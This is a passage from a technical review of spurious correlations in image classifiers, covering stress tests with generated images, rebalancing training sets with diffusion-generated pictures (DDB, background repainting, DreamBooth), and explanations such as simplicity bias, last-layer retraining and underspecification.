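All four comparisons go in the expected direction, but the counts are small. If the flower made no difference, all nine of DALL·E 2's "bees" would be in the flower pictures only about once in 1,000 times. For the two photographs of "bees", that would happen about 25% of the time, and for four "fences" about 6% of the time. With Stable Diffusion, failures on crayfish rose from four to 16 when the prompt included a net, but failures on flies rose only from one to two. The evidence that the net causes errors is therefore fairly good across generators. For flies on flowers, the evidence comes mainly from Imagen and DALL·E 2, and the photographs add little.

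Agreement between generators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many were trained on overlapping collections of web images and may share biases.

In a larger check on the other 36 pairs, the researchers downloaded the first 100 photographs for each prompt and tested five ResNet-50s on them. The error was more common with the discovered caption for six pairs. This table shows four of them, with the percentage of photographs that received the wrong label, first for the plain prompt and then with the caption added.

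| Object and added caption | Wrong label | Generated pictures | Web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying | hummingbird | 0.0032 → 7.35 | 1.10 → 10.31 |
| Chameleon, orange and white, holding a stick | agama | 0.15 → 1.01 | 1.70 → 4.35 |
| Lighthouse, on a small island at the horizon | submarine | 0.041 → 12.5 | 0.38 → 2.68 |
| Lighter, with a flame | candle | 5.37 → 41.67 | 0.65 → 2.63 |

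The generated pictures predicted the direction of the change but not its size. The rates on photographs and generated pictures are close for flying robins, but for lighters the rate on photographs is about a sixteenth of the rate on generated pictures.

For the remaining 30 pairs, the wrong label never appeared on the photographs, with or without the caption. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few. That is plausible for most of the pairs, which had error rates of a few per cent or less on generated pictures, but not for the six with rates above 12%. In generated pictures, the classifier had labelled 75% of white envelopes with a red dot as "ping-pong ball" and 42% of fluffy white feather boas as "maltese dog". At similar rates, 100 photographs would have produced dozens of errors. Either the search engine returned photographs that didn't match the captions, or these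 failures depended on how Imagen draws envelopes and boas.

Another check is to search the classifier's training data, which should contain the spurious correlation if it caused the failure. Wiles and colleagues took a generated mushroom that a vision transformer had labelled "snail" and looked for the most similar training photographs. The ten nearest were all snails, and they shared features with the generated picture, such as human skin and a grassy background, that the ten nearest mushroom photographs lacked. The same search for a flagpole labelled "ski" found photographs of skis with snow and blue sky.

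This evidence is suggestive, but the search was slightly circular because it measured similarity with the transformer's own features. A picture that the transformer labels "snail" will tend to be close to snails by that measure. Counting how many mushrooms and snails in the training set appear in someone's hand would be a cleaner test.

### A larger comparison, with X-rays

Medical imaging allows a more systematic comparison between generated and real tests, because hospitals record which scanner took each image. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated X-rays would predict how a classifier's performance changes on images from a different make of scanner. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one make, then measured the change in performance on real X-rays from another,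 after matching the two sets by age group and by the share of patients with pneumonia.

Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that condenses an image into a set of hidden numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Besides the image, the network receives the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex, but no text. To simulate a different scanner, the program keeps the hidden numbers, replaces the scanner type and rebuilds the image, so most of the patient's anatomy stays the same.

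For comparison, the researchers applied five simple changes to the original images: gamma correction, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. The table shows the correlation between performance changes in each kind of test and those on real images, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The last column shows how often the generated test correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall.

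| Change | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple change | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, different scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| X-rays, other recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| X-rays, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammograms, different scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

These are good results, but the 0.93 correlation for scanners is less impressive than it looks. It comes from 18 measurements, nine classifiers for each direction of the change. Performance fell on one make of scanner and rose on the other, so a test that predicts only this difference will have a high correlation.

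Kendall's $\tau$ helps to separate the two questions. It is the share of measurement pairs that the two tests put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Of the 153 pairs, 81 combine one measurement from each scanner. If the generated test ordered all 81 correctly and the rest at random, $\tau$ would be about $81/153 \approx 0.53$. The published value is 0.49. So if performance fell in every run on one scanner and rose in every run on the other, the generated X-rays showed which scanner would lower performance but not which classifiers it would affect most. For recorded sex, $\tau$ was 0.70, more than the difference between the two groups could produce alone, so in that case the test helped to rank the classifiers.

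The generated test underestimated the drop in performance at classifying breast density in mammograms. On the scanner with the largest underestimate, the test's average error was 0.031, only slightly better than the 0.033 of the best simple change.

Stammel and colleagues trained the generator without the diagnoses or the test patients, but they included images from all of the scanners, even the ones they later simulated, so a hospital can't use this method to predict performance on a scanner from which it has no images. They also note that changing the recorded sex may change other features correlated with sex in the data, which is the same problem as the empty plates. A text-to-image model has probably learned from many real examples of dogs on beaches, but it has far fewer to draw on for places where people rarely photograph dogs, and the X-ray results don't show that it can generate those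 scenes accurately.

### Why generated pictures aren't enough

In principle, a classifier can be almost perfect on generated pictures and fail on nearly every photograph. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) constructs an example. Like the work of Adamkiewicz and colleagues, the paper is about training on generated data, but the construction applies equally to testing.

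They captioned 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears and had three current generators recreate all of them from the captions. A fourth, slower generator recreated 1,000. A network trained to tell photographs from generated pictures was almost always right for all four generators, even though many of the pictures look real to people. They then trained a classifier on generated pictures with the correct labels and photographs with the opposite labels. It misclassified at most 0.5% of generated pictures and 99.25% of photographs.

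The researchers acknowledge that nobody would train such a classifier by accident. It works because generated pictures contain traces that a network can detect, so the network can follow one rule when the traces are present and another when they are absent. A test using only generated pictures could not reveal the second rule.

Ordinary classifiers behave much better. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks of many designs on generated pictures alone, and those that made more errors on generated pictures also tended to make more errors on photographs. For one generator, the error rate on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in the error rate on photographs. The relationship may be weaker for the classifiers that most of these tests examine, which were trained only on photographs. Still, it suggests that generated pictures can be useful for comparing classifiers even when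 the error rates themselves are inaccurate.

### A procedure for accepting a failure

Suppose a dog-versus-cat classifier mislabels 20% of generated cats on lawns. Before blaming the lawn, a tester can go through these checks:

1. Generate cats without a lawn, using the same generator, the same style of prompt and the same filter. If the classifier fails on 20% of those too, the lawn isn't the cause.
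2. Have someone who doesn't know the classifier's answers look at the failures and at a similar number of successes, in both contexts. Remove pictures without a cat, or with the wrong background, from all four groups, and recalculate the rates.
3. List what else differs between the two contexts, such as the cats' size, breed and pose, and vary the likeliest rival separately. A grid of small and large cats, on lawns and indoors, does for cats what food and grass did for plates.
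4. Repeat the measurement on new pictures, with the number fixed in advance and a stricter threshold if the lawn was one of many contexts tried.
5. Repeat it with a generator from a different developer.
6. Collect photographs of cats on lawns and indoors, check that they match the descriptions, and compare the failure rates. If the true rates are 20% and 5%, about 75 photographs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller gaps need many more.

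If a failure passes the first five checks but no photographs exist for the sixth, it is reasonable to hypothesize that the classifier is at fault. Only the sixth check gives a failure rate for real cats, and that rate applies only to cats like those in the photographs.

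## Does training on generated images remove the dependence?

If a classifier mislabels cats on lawns because few of its training photographs show them, adding generated images of cats on lawns to the training set should reduce the errors. The result also tests that explanation. If the errors remain, either the lawn wasn't the cause or the generated images were poor training data.

An improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because extra pictures can help for reasons unrelated to lawns. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, tested this with a smile classifier trained first on generated portraits and then on photographs in which smiling was correlated with gender. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without generated portraits, 69.6% when the generated portraits had the same skew as the photographs, and 82.3% when they were balanced. Nearly half of the gain therefore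 came from adding pictures that kept the correlation, and only the other 13 points support the diagnosis.

### Balancing the groups

In the invented collection of 2,000 photographs, 900 generated pictures for each rare group would make all four groups equal:

| Group | Photographs | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs outdoors | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Dogs indoors | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Cats indoors | 950 | 0 | 950 |
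| Cats outdoors | 50 | 900 | 950 |

The share of dogs among the outdoor pictures falls from 95% to 50%, so being outdoors no longer predicts the label.

Reweighting achieves the same balance without a generator, by counting each of the 100 exceptions 19 times. GroupDRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. If $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ its weight, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

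$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1 .$$

After each step, the program multiplies $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This shifts weight toward groups with a high loss. Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need group labels for the training photographs. It trains a classifier briefly, then trains another with more weight on the photographs that the first one got wrong.

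However, counting each of 50 cat photographs 19 times adds no new images, and a large network can memorise the 50. Weighting also can't help a group that has no photographs. A generator can supply 900 different cats, if it draws them properly.

### Putting a dog in the cat's place

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *DDB*, short for Diffusion Driven Balancing, keep the scene and replace the animal. To make a dog on a sofa, they start from a photograph of a cat on a sofa:

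1. They learn a "word" for each class by textual inversion, as for ImageNet\*, from 20 to 40 photographs.
2. They pick the training photographs on which an ordinary classifier has the lowest loss, since these probably show the usual context. On Waterbirds, 1,292 of the 1,300 landbirds they picked were on land.
3. A segmentation program, given the prompt "animal", marks the cat's pixels.
4. Stable Diffusion repaints those pixels, with the learned word for "dog" in the prompt.
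5. The ordinary classifier helps to discard poor pictures.
6. They retrain the classifier on the photographs and the remaining generated pictures.

In the fourth step, noise enters only inside the mask. If $z_0$ is the compressed photograph, $M$ is 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere, and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the noisy version is

$$z_t = (1-M)\odot z_0 + M\odot\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\right),$$

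where $\bar\alpha_t$ gets smaller as the noise level rises. The sofa stays as it was.

A picture has to pass two checks in the fifth step. The classifier's confidence in "cat" must be lower than its average confidence on the cat training photographs. The new pixels must also contribute enough to the "dog" score $f_{\text{dog}}$. To measure this, the program blends the old picture $x$ gradually into the new one $x'$ and credits each pixel $k$ with

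$$(x'_k-x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{\text{dog}}\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha .$$

The sum over the mask has to exceed a threshold.

On the bench-and-bike version of MetaShift, the checks rejected 134 of 400 dogs painted over cats and 299 of 400 cats painted over dogs. The researchers explain that many of the original dog photographs show a tiny dog or none at all, which is consistent with the wrong labels that Zaigrajew and colleagues found. The checks may also reject good pictures, such as a convincing dog on a sofa that the biased classifier still firmly labels "cat", which is the kind of picture the new training set needs.

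The remaining pictures add 266 dogs to the 611 cats on sofas and beds, and 101 cats to the 512 dogs with benches and bikes. The share of cats among the sofa and bed pictures falls from 100% to 70%, and the share of dogs among the bench and bike pictures falls from 100% to 84%. These counts understate the effect because each class's generated pictures have their own term in the loss, with a weight of up to 10.

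The table gives worst-group accuracy on real photographs as a percentage, with average accuracy in brackets. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, labelled blond or not blond, and most of the blond ones are women. The comparison figures come from earlier papers.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.6 (90.2) | 42.2 (96.0) | 67.0 (73.9) |
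| JTT | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 64.6 (74.4) |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9 (93.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 72.8 (77.5) |
| DaC, which recombines parts of real photographs | 92.3 (95.3) | 81.9 (91.4) | 78.3 (79.3) |
| DDB | 93.0 (93.6) | 85.8 (87.3) | 81.2 (81.3) |

DDB is far better than ordinary training on all three benchmarks, but its lead over methods that don't generate images is small or absent. It ties with last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and does worse on CelebA, in both worst-group and average accuracy. It leads on MetaShift, where the training photographs contain no exceptions to reweight, but that test set is so small that each accuracy is uncertain by about five points, and its lead over DaC could be due to chance.

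On MetaShift, the classifier retrained with DDB loses much of its lean and also tells cats and dogs apart better, with the separation between them rising from a little under 0.5 to about 0.63. Last-layer retraining in *HSFM* did not show this improvement in separation.

The researchers tuned DDB for worst-group accuracy on validation photographs, and in MetaShift those photographs show shelves, as the test photographs do. DDB's figures may also be hard to reproduce. Yadav and colleagues report 88.4% for it on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift, and they probably ran it themselves, since they also report a result for it on a fox-and-wolf dataset they made. Their figures differ from the original ones by three to five points, which is more than most of the differences between the better methods.

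### Putting the same bird in four places

Yadav and colleagues keep the animal and repaint what surrounds it. On Waterbirds, each photograph gets four new backgrounds: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. Their own table of group sizes gives 280 waterbirds on land after this step, exactly five times the original 56, so it apparently counts each variant under its old background. Counting by the new background instead gives a very different picture:

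| Group | Photographs | Photographs and variants |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 10,862 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 7,548 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 2,204 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,018 | 3,166 |

The share of waterbirds shown on land rises from 5% to 41%, but variety rises less because all the new pictures show the same 1,074 waterbirds.

Adding these pictures to the training set would still let the network use the background when it helps. The researchers therefore first train the network to produce similar features for two variants of the same photograph. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the features of one bird on a lake and in a forest, the loss for $z_a$ is

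$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_a,z_b)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n\neq a}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_a,z_n)/\tau\big)},$$

where sim is the cosine, $\tau$ is 0.2, and the sum covers all the other pictures in the batch. The loss is low when the two features are close to each other and far from those of other birds. Features of the lake don't help, because other birds have a lake too and this one also appears without it. The labels enter only afterwards, in a short round of ordinary training followed by GroupDRO.

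With generated pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 92.5% on Waterbirds and from 61.3% to 81.7% on MetaShift. GroupDRO without generated pictures reached 91.6% and 67.1%. As with DDB, the advantage is clear only on MetaShift, the benchmark without exceptions.

An ablation on Waterbirds suggests that the generated images themselves account for little of the improvement. Training on the variants with GroupDRO, without the feature-matching stage, gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%, slightly below the 91.6% GroupDRO reached on the original photographs alone. The choice of learning rates mattered more, since using one rate for all layers lowered worst-group accuracy to 85.8%.

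The prompts for the foxes and wolves did not include the two test contexts, autumn and dim light. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 74.9% to 87.4%, so the benefit extended to contexts absent from the generated images. Last-layer retraining reached a similar accuracy, 87.3%.

### When exceptions are very rare

*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of generating pictures for each group. Plain Stable Diffusion gets only a prompt, and often generates water when asked for a waterbird on land. LoRA adapts the generator to one group's photographs by training a small set of extra weights. DreamBooth trains the generator to associate a made-up word with the group. Clustered DreamBooth first sorts the group into clusters of similar-looking images and trains a generator on each, because a single word has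 trouble representing hundreds of different people.

For every method, the researchers generated 5,000 pictures per group, kept the 75% with the highest CLIP scores, trained a classifier on them, and retrained only its last layer on the photographs. They repeated the comparison with exceptions cut to 0.1% of the training photographs. UTKFace contains portraits of adults and children, where gender is the label and age is the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first for the original data and then with 0.1% exceptions.

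| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7 → 29.0 | 47.8 → 31.7 | 74.3 → 31.0 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 → 23.5 | 88.9 → 27.2 | 81.6 → 30.5 |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 74.6 → 69.9 | 76.4 → 77.1 | 62.0 → 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 → 61.5 | 82.3 → 73.5 | 68.6 → 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 78.8 | 57.9 → 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 → 84.2 | 84.1 → 81.8 | 76.0 → 60.5 |

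GroupDRO outperforms training on every kind of generated image on the original data, but its performance collapses when almost no exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, remain. A dataset the size of Waterbirds would then have about five, too few to represent a class however they are weighted. The generator can still produce such images because its own training data included waterbirds on land. For developers with a few dozen real exceptions, these results favour trying reweighting first.

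UTKFace shows that a classifier can depend on a spurious feature even when training on generated images doesn't help. On the original data, three of the four methods did worse than ordinary training, although age clearly misleads the classifier. The problem was the generated images. The researchers found that the girls DreamBooth generated covered a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds, and that many of the generated exceptions in the 0.1% version were irrelevant or looked unlike the dataset.

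Generated pictures can also be combined with reweighting. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that looks for the spurious features itself. A language model lists the objects and the background in a caption, and editing programs remove or replace them one at a time. If the classifier then fails, the system treats the missing item as a likely spurious feature and adapts Stable Diffusion to the edited pictures. On photographs of small dogs, mostly indoors, and big dogs, mostly outdoors, adding the new pictures to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy from 42.3% to 51.6%. GroupDRO alone reached 75.4%, and adding the pictures raised that to 78.7%. Pictures generated without this procedure lowered the accuracy of ordinary training to 39.6%, presumably because they repeated the skew.

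### Learning to recognise the generator

All 1,800 generated pictures in the invented collection are exceptions to the old outdoors rule. If the classifier can tell generated pictures from photographs, it can label photographs "dog" outdoors and "cat" indoors, and reverse those labels for generated pictures. This new rule gets 3,700 of the 3,800 pictures right, or 97%, which is better than the old rule did, but it gives real photographs the same labels as before.

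Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding generated pictures to a skewed set of photographs always leaves some link between label, context and source, because the photographs themselves remain skewed. They propose training the network on balanced generated pictures first and on photographs afterwards, so that it never trains on the two kinds together.

An experiment on a dataset of dogs and birds compared this with two ways of mixing. Worst-group accuracy on real photographs, averaged over several degrees of skew, was 30.6% after training on photographs alone.

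| Use of generated pictures | Worst group, real photographs | Worst group, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the rare groups only | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Added equally to all groups | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Used first, photographs afterwards | 72.6% | 89.2% |

Testing on generated pictures overstates the performance of all three by up to 32 points. It also reverses the ranking of the two mixing methods, although their ranking on real photographs is somewhat uncertain because those scores have a margin of six to eight points. The evaluations of DDB and the background method avoid this problem by using the usual benchmark photographs.

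Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, found that classifiers used the traces that repainting leaves in an image. They repainted people in the training photographs as the other gender and added the results to the originals. Since the originals showed more men than women, most of the repainted images showed women. The researchers then repainted one random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. This shouldn't affect the person's apparent gender, but the ratio of men to women predicted by a ResNet-50 fell from 3.7 to 1.5, and a second network's ratio fell from 3.2 to 0.6. When every training picture contained a repainted person, so that the traces were not associated with either gender, the ratios barely changed.

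Similar confusion arises when the training images for different classes come from different sources. In *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026), a model trained on generated pictures of its older classes and photographs of only its newest ones tended to assign real photographs to the newest classes.

Real photographs of the rare group avoid the problem where they exist. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that photographs retrieved from existing collections were better for training than generated images. Even slight generator artefacts lowered accuracy on aircraft types, but they mattered less for broad ImageNet classes. The amount of real data also matters. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), adding 40,000 generated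 scan slices to at least 40,000 real ones improved results both on average and for the worst-performing patient group, but adding them to only 500 real slices made results worse.

### Lower averages and other shortcuts

A classifier that stops using a helpful correlation will make more errors where the correlation holds. On CelebA, DDB raised worst-group accuracy by 44 points but lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 87.3%. Last-layer retraining lowered the average only to 91.3%, so part of the loss was avoidable. The fine-tuned models in SpuriVerse also lost accuracy on ordinary questions.

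Average accuracy on Waterbirds rises from 90.2% to 93.6% with DDB but falls from 96.9% to 89.6% when *ASPIRE* adds its pictures to ordinary training. The two papers probably weight the groups differently, because their starting averages differ even though their starting worst-group accuracies are almost the same (74.6% and 74.4%). An average that weights all groups equally can rise even if accuracy on the common groups falls, so a developer should calculate the average with the mix of pictures expected in use.

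Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. Alavi cites 2023 evidence of this, called the Whac-a-Mole effect, and points out that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. In a possible example from Hirota and colleagues, reweighting reduced how much a ResNet-50's object labels revealed about gender, but it increased the network's lean towards one gender when the researchers masked the people, from a ratio of 6.3 to 9.1. Training only on pictures with repainted people improved both measures, lowering the ratio to 1.1. The scene around each person stayed the same while the gender changed, so unlabelled cues became balanced as well.

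The side effect is largely untested for DDB and the background method. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that benchmarks of this kind mainly check whether a model avoids a known shortcut. The shelf photographs can't show whether a classifier that has stopped relying on sofas now relies more on collars or picture style. Running the same grid of contexts and styles before and after retraining would test whether reliance on style has changed, and varying collars too would test the same for collars.

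## What do these failures say about generalisation?

A dog-versus-cat classifier that labels a dog on a sofa "cat" may never have learned what a dog looks like, or it may have learned this but give the sofa too much weight. Several rules may have fitted its training photographs equally well, so that another training run would have produced a classifier without this fault. The sofa may also be reasonable evidence of a cat, which the classifier should overrule only when the dog is clearly visible. More than one of these explanations can be partly true, and each requires a different fix.

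### A simple cue can crowd out the object

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to settle on simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can be extreme. They call a feature simple if a boundary with few straight pieces is enough to separate the labels. For telling white swans from bears, colour is a simple feature that works for nearly every picture but fails on polar bears. Shape works for polar bears too, but needs a more complicated boundary.

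In their main image experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph underneath. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to get the label right. Four networks, including a ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time across the pictures. Shuffling the digits left the networks' scores unrelated to the labels, while shuffling the photographs changed almost nothing. One of the networks reached 95.4% on cars and trucks without the digits, so the photographs weren't too hard to learn.

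In a test with artificial data, the simple feature predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, while the complex ones always did. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help.

These results are strong, but they come from unusual data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that nobody has a general definition of a "feature", which is why such experiments use partly artificial pictures. In the digit experiment, the two halves of each picture also always agreed during training, whereas most photograph collections contain some exceptions to such patterns.

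In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) repeated this kind of experiment, varying how often the digit matched the lower picture in training. When it always matched, their network misclassified every picture in the worst group of mismatched test pictures. When it matched in 99% or 95% of training pictures, the network's features contained nearly as much information about the lower picture as those of a network trained without misleading digits. They measured this by fitting a linear classifier to the features of the second-to-last layer.

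Such measurements need care because general-purpose features can separate some objects that a network never learned. In a control experiment, the researchers trained networks on the digits alone, then fitted linear classifiers to separate the lower pictures, which the networks had never seen. These classifiers scored 92.1% on coats and dresses and 61.4% on cars and trucks. With a perfect correlation, the original networks did about as well as this control on clothes and vehicles, so there is no sign that they had learned either. With 1% or 5% exceptions to the correlation, they did better than the control.

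*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) similarly reports that complex features keep some influence when the simple ones work only for certain subgroups. It is therefore most plausible that a classifier never learned the object when its training set has no exceptions to the spurious correlation, as in the bench-and-bike version of MetaShift.

### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned to recognise the object but gives context too much weight, changing the weight it gives to each should be enough to repair it. Kirichenko and colleagues first tested whether networks trained on Waterbirds could recognise birds without a background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

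| Training birds on their usual background | Test birds on land or water | Test birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94 |

The correlation hardly affected how well the networks recognised a bird shown by itself. To use this ability, the researchers discarded the last layer and trained a new one on photographs in which all four groups were equally common, a method they call deep feature reweighting. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA.

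Retraining the last layer also worked when the rest of the network had been trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Retraining that layer on a balanced set that included both groups raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%.

Networks also don't seem to prefer backgrounds as such. When the researchers made the background the label and the bird the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%. The network made errors by relying on the bird, much as it had relied on the background when classifying birds.

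The main weakness of this evidence is that the networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. The last-layer method reached 88.7% on Waterbirds when the rest of the network had trained only on ImageNet, but 53.9% when the network had no ImageNet training. Most of the features used to recognise birds therefore seem to have come from ImageNet, not from the skewed photographs. The CelebA result is more convincing because a network without ImageNet training improved from 39.8% to 85.0%.

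A small network trained from scratch on coloured digits gives similar evidence. The labels were five pairs of digits, and each pair usually appeared in a particular colour.

| Training digits in their usual colour | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

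The network scored 94.5% without any correlation. Retraining recovers most of the loss when at least 5% of the digits are exceptions, but noticeably less when exceptions are rarer.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, later applied last-layer retraining to medical images. They concluded that it can improve performance on the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues' own texture results suggest that some biases lie in earlier layers. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.

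### Cues that spread through the network

Retraining the last layer may fail if the cue and the object have already become mixed in earlier layers. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) traced how far into a network a cue's effect can still be undone at the place where the cue entered.

They started with a picture $x$ and a copy $x'$ without the cue, such as a bird with and without its usual background, and ran both through the network. At one layer, they replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the network finish. If $z(x)$ is the score for the original prediction and $z_l$ the score after the replacement at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

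$$W_l = \frac{z(x)-z_l}{z(x)-z(x')} .$$

A $W_l$ near 1 means the cue still acts through its original location, and a $W_l$ near 0 means changing that location no longer matters. For a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two datasets, $W_l$ fell to a low level and stayed there in 86% to 93% of cases, typically a little over halfway through the network. In 80% to 89% of cases, the difference between the two runs had begun to spread to other locations before $W_l$ dropped. Wang and Lu call the later stage "evidence lock-in".

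The subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, is easy to misread. It refers to pictures that did contain the cue, which still affects how the classifier labels them after someone has altered only some of the classifier's internal values. A classifier that receives the copy without the cue retains nothing of the cue from the original.

Part of the result also follows from the design. A vision transformer of this kind takes its label from a global token, a set of values with no location in the image, and the researchers left that token unchanged. Once the token has collected its information, replacing values elsewhere can't change the label. The depth at which replacements stop having an effect is therefore more informative than the fact that they stop.

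Wang and Lu use the finding to choose a layer for each picture and correct the cue at that layer. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 77.3%, compared with 66.2% for last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, it reached 93.8%, compared with 89.8% for last-layer retraining. But unlike last-layer retraining, their method needs a mask that marks the cue in every test picture.

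They also report how much of the cue's effect on the prediction remains after each correction. The figure is 0.61 for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and 0.14 for their method. By their definition, an uncorrected classifier should score exactly 1, but it scores 0.89 in their table, so these figures are hard to interpret.

Information about the background can spread to every location and still occupy its own features. A repair in the last layer can then work by giving those features no weight. This may be roughly what happens on Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

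### Several rules that fit equally well

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) offers a different explanation. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Accuracy on that held-out data then can't determine which of these models a developer gets.

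They illustrate this with a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. A rate of 0.2 per day fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$, but also $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$. Early data can't distinguish between such pairs, but the forecasts can differ enormously. Two fits in the paper predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

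If a collection has no indoor dogs and no outdoor cats, a rule about animals and a rule about scenes can both classify every image in it correctly. Even if the collection includes a few indoor dogs or outdoor cats, a rule that uses only the animal and one that also gives the scene some weight may fit the data equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, in which using the spurious feature improves ordinary accuracy. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. The marks help a classifier predict the diagnosis, so any successfully trained classifier should learn to use them. Models trained in the same way should therefore share the same fault if the conflict is structural, but differ in their faults if the problem is underspecified.

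One test of how a model generalises is to retrain it several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random starting point, check that ordinary accuracy stays the same, and then compare the retrained models on shifted data. Researchers who did this reported differences in every application they studied, including ImageNet classifiers.

For the shortcuts in this report, the faults that training runs share look larger than the differences between runs. Over five training runs on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in average accuracy and 2.4 points in worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied by 2.8 points, while average accuracy hardly varied. Average accuracy hides real differences between runs, but they are small beside the 18 and 41 points that last-layer retraining recovered. In tests by Wiles and colleagues, a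 retrained copy of a ResNet-50 also misclassified most of the pictures that the original had misclassified.

Training a model from different random starts reveals only a few of the rules that might fit the data, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. Other model designs and training settings could produce larger differences.

### Does higher ordinary accuracy bring robustness?

If many models have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, small differences in it may not predict much about how they will do elsewhere. In an extreme case from genetics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genetic data, mostly from British people. The rank correlation between the models' performance on British and non-British people was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

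Image classifiers often show a closer relationship between standard accuracy and robustness. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to lose less accuracy when ImageNet-9 images had their backgrounds swapped. On ImageNet\*, the slope of accuracy on shifted images against ImageNet accuracy was highest for changes of background.

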